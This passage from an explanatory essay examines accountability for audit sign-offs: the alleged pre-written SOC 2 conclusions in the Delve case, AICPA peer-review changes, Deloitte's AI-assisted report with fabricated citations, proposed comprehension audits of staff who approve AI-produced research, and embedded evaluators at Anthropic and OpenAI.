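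According to a commentary by Development Corporate, the investigation found identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes, in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusions were allegedly in the reports before clients supplied any information. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote those conclusions and that audit firms then signed them without independent checks.

Delve denies this. It describes itself as an automation platform that gives templates to auditors, and according to AIChief, it says independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", as quoted in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. Accorp,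 one of two audit firms that DeepDelver links to nearly all of Delve's recent clients, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

The identical text is weaker evidence than it seems, because professional standards prescribe part of the wording of any auditor's opinion and Delve's templates could explain much of the rest. But a template shouldn't contain the result of a test that nobody has run yet. The case against Delve therefore depends more on when someone wrote the conclusions than on how similar the reports are. If the conclusions came before the tests, the signatures on them were worth no more than those of an auditor who signs for everyone.

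The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an important backer of Delve, soon dropped it from its directory, which one of the founders described as parting ways. In April 2026 a Business Insider article, reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, reported that a lawsuit over a data breach at the AI training company Mercor also named Delve as a defendant, because Delve had certified the compliance of another company in the case. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if Delve's certifications are flawed, liability may also fall on the companies that relied on them.

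DeepDelver calls the product "practically devoid of any real AI", so the case should not be read as a warning against AI auditors. By DeepDelver's account, the one AI feature was a chat assistant that often flagged the evidence on the platform as insufficient. If that is true, the human auditors should have raised the same objection.

If the allegations are true, they show that a rule requiring a human signature can fail completely while everyone appears to follow it. The law required an accountant's signature, and the reports allegedly carried one. The people involved had little reason to want the auditor to refuse to sign. The client needed a report to win business, the vendor had promised one quickly, and the auditor depended on the vendor for clients. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. A refusal would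 mainly have helped the client's customers, who had no part in choosing the auditor.

### What the accounting profession did about it

The AICPA has responded mainly by addressing auditors' independence from the companies that make their tools. *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy, lists contract terms that could compromise an auditor, such as those that let the vendor set the audit fee, impose a deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. A vendor that supplies most of an auditor's clients has power over the auditor even without such terms. If safeguards can't remove a serious threat to independence, the auditor must decline the work or withdraw.

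These rules cover a relationship that older independence rules can miss. An auditor may own no shares in the client and have no friends there, yet depend on the vendor whose software they both use. The audit firm Linford & Co asks whether an auditor affiliated with a vendor would tell a client about a fault in the vendor's tool. The same question would apply to a certifier that got most of its chatbot audits through the company that supplied its LLM judge.

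The AICPA has also changed peer review, the process in which accounting firms inspect each other's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading a single file is often not enough, because a template can look good until someone compares it with another client's report. If the timetable looks unreasonable or other warning signs appear, reviewers may now select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Engagements that are identical in these ways were not designed around each client's risks, so they do not meet professional standards.

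Five files are enough to expose a firm that copies most of its work. If half of a firm's many reports are copies of one template, a random five will include at least two copies 81% of the time. If a fifth are copies, the chance is 26%. Software could compare every report a firm signed in a year, so it could do this check on human auditors much better.

Peer review also misses people outside the system. Pawlicki says that CPAs who sign fraudulent reports without being enrolled in peer review are breaking state law, as are unlicensed people who pose as CPAs. State boards are responsible for catching them. Since June 2026, AICPA staff have planned to contact the leaders of peer reviews at firms with SOC 2 practices early in the process, and subject experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according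 to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### When the errors did come from AI

A 2025 case involving Deloitte Australia was closer to what people fear from automated audits. The firm charged the Australian government about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited nonexistent academic works and contained a quotation falsely attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and refunded the final instalment of its fee. The government said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

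Deloitte was easy to identify and could afford to pay, so the client got some of its money back. Nobody accused the firm of being a shell company or of signing without doing any work. Its accountability still did not prevent the errors, which anyone could have found by looking up each reference.

Rudge could read the report only because it was published. A SOC 2 report goes only to specified parties, so an outsider is much less likely to spot a fault in one. Because fewer people will check confidential reports, an auditor who signs them needs closer inspection than one whose work is public.

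The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a proper examination costs a firm $10,000 more than a rubber stamp, each rubber-stamped report has a 1% chance of exposure, and exposure costs the firm $200,000. Skipping the work then saves the firm $10,000 per report, at an expected cost of $2,000. Careful work becomes cheaper if the chance of exposure rises above 5% or the cost of exposure rises above $1 million. Many auditors would do the work properly anyway, out of professional pride, but they would have to compete on price with those who didn't.

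### Testing whether the signer understands

An auditor can be licensed, independent and worried about being sued, and still not understand the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a direct test of understanding for frontier AI companies, whose staff increasingly approve code and experiments that AI produced. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning it completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the result.

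In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change in how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.

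For each important aspect of the work, at least one person on the team must be able to answer questions. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can. The auditor can pass the team, pass it on condition that it fills a gap, or fail it. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has shown that it understands the work. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

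Random sampling would keep the number of meetings manageable. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5% of it, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. A small sample can detect a problem but can't measure it well, since one failure in 17 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 29%.

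Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. They analysed code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the second quarter of 2026. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. These figures exclude accounts that submit very large numbers of changes.

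Formal approval hardly changed over the same period, so someone who counted only completed reviews would have noticed no difference. About 80% of the changes without detectable AI use were still reviewed by someone other than the author.

The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in 2026 than in early 2024, or about 2.8 times as much. Multiplying 2.8 by the two comment rates gives 1.0 and 1.3, so reviewers may have written roughly as many comments as before, or slightly more, and spread them over nearly three times as much code, rather than become lazier. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled rates. Fewer comments for the same amount of code could also mean that the code had improved, or that an AI reviewer had already dealt with the small problems. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat such figures as a reason to look more closely, not as proof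 that understanding has declined.

No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that their grading criteria are immature. Because they expect staff to try to cram, they want short notice and questions that follow up on earlier answers. To reduce the risk of creating scapegoats, the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described, they would have the team answer collectively and forbid managers to punish anyone for a failed audit.

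That protection would be harder to offer professional auditors, because the threat of punishment is part of what gives their signatures value. Bodkin and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. One compromise would be to suspend the certificate after a failed test and save personal penalties for auditors who claimed to have done work they hadn't.

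In a version for certifiers, an accreditation body could pick the certificate for the bank's chatbot and question the person who signed it. It could ask why the limit on failures is 4.5%, how many failures the LLM judge misses and how the certifier knows, and why the nine replies that sent women to an adviser did or did not count as failures. A signatory who had skimmed 20 transcripts would probably struggle with the question about missed failures. The accreditation body would learn that within 90 minutes, without repeating the audit.

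### Access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even a conscientious auditor can understand only what the company is willing to show. Outside evaluators of frontier models had long worked with limited access, but in late 2026 two developers gave some of them more.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information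 and request delays.

The lack of a veto is a gain because an auditor who can publish an unwelcome conclusion has some of the power that comes with refusing to sign. Redactions are less harmful than a veto but can still weaken a report considerably, as they did with METR's October assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. A delay can matter even more. If an assessor finishes a critical report a week before a model's launch and agrees to wait six weeks, it comes too late to affect the launch.

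The comparison with bank examiners fits METR's access better than its authority. Examiners work for a public regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Bodkin and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a developer for revenue or continued access have a reason to be lenient. They would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders the developer doesn't choose. Anthropic itself has called for a legal requirement to admit independent evaluators.

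These assessors also don't sign anything off. They can publish what they find, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Neither company's commitment includes testing whether its staff understand what they approve, according to Bodkin and colleagues, although assessors with this much access would be well placed to test it.

### Sign-off without a person

If a signature is meant to hold someone liable for mistakes, the liable party need not be human. The rules for SOC 2 reports and accredited certificates would have to change first, but a legislator could reasonably ask what would be lost by changing them.

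| Arrangement | What it could replace | What it would not replace |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is liable and no person signs | Compensation, and a reason for the firm to use accurate tools | A professional who can refuse the firm's instructions |
| An insurer covers the harm | Compensation from a firm that can't pay, and a price for the risk | Attention to harm that never leads to a claim |
| The vendor guarantees its tool | Part of the auditor's own testing of the tool | The choice of tests and limits |

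Making the firm liable would require the least change, since certification standards already hold it responsible. A solvent firm that expects to pay for its software's errors has good reason to measure them. The arrangement fails if the firm has no assets to lose. DeepDelver alleges that some of the auditors in the Delve case worked through empty American companies, and a court judgment against an empty company is worth very little. The owners of such a company can also close it and open another, whereas an accountant who loses a licence can't get a new one by renaming the business.

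An insurer could make up for a firm's lack of money and would want to inspect the system before covering it. The accounting profession has already moved in this direction. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in October 2026 to offer a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The SOC 2 part still needs a licensed accountant, so the review adds to the signature instead of replacing it.

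Insurers care about the claims they will have to pay, which can be a small part of the harm. Suppose the bank's chatbot wrongly discourages 1,000 women from applying for a loan and each loses €500, for a total of €500,000. A woman whom the chatbot politely steered away may never learn that it sent a man with the same income to the application form. If one in 100 finds out and claims her loss, the insurer pays €5,000 and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance would work better for leaked data or a wrong interest rate, which customers are more likely to notice.

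A vendor could guarantee the tool itself, for example by promising to pay compensation if its LLM judge misses more than 20% of failures. Vendors would then have to measure their error rates, and those with poor tools would pay more compensation.

But a tool can perform as promised and still lead to a wrong certificate, in which case the vendor would owe nothing. The judge in the earlier example missed exactly 20% of the failures, and once a reviewer had removed its false alarms, the bank's chatbot passed when it should have failed. A fault in a popular judge could also affect hundreds of certificates, and the vendor might not survive the claims. And if a vendor has to pay when an auditor finds a fault, it has one more reason to prefer auditors who don't look for faults, so the AICPA's rules on independence would matter more.

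All three arrangements pay out after the harm, while a signatory can prevent it by refusing to sign. A program would also withhold the certificate whenever the measured failure rate exceeded 4.5%, and it would have no fee to lose by doing so. A good auditor might also refuse because 4.5% was the wrong limit, or because nobody had tested how the chatbot treats people with gambling problems. A language model could raise either objection, perhaps sooner than the auditor would, but the objection would stop the certificate only if the certifier had agreed in advance to act on it.
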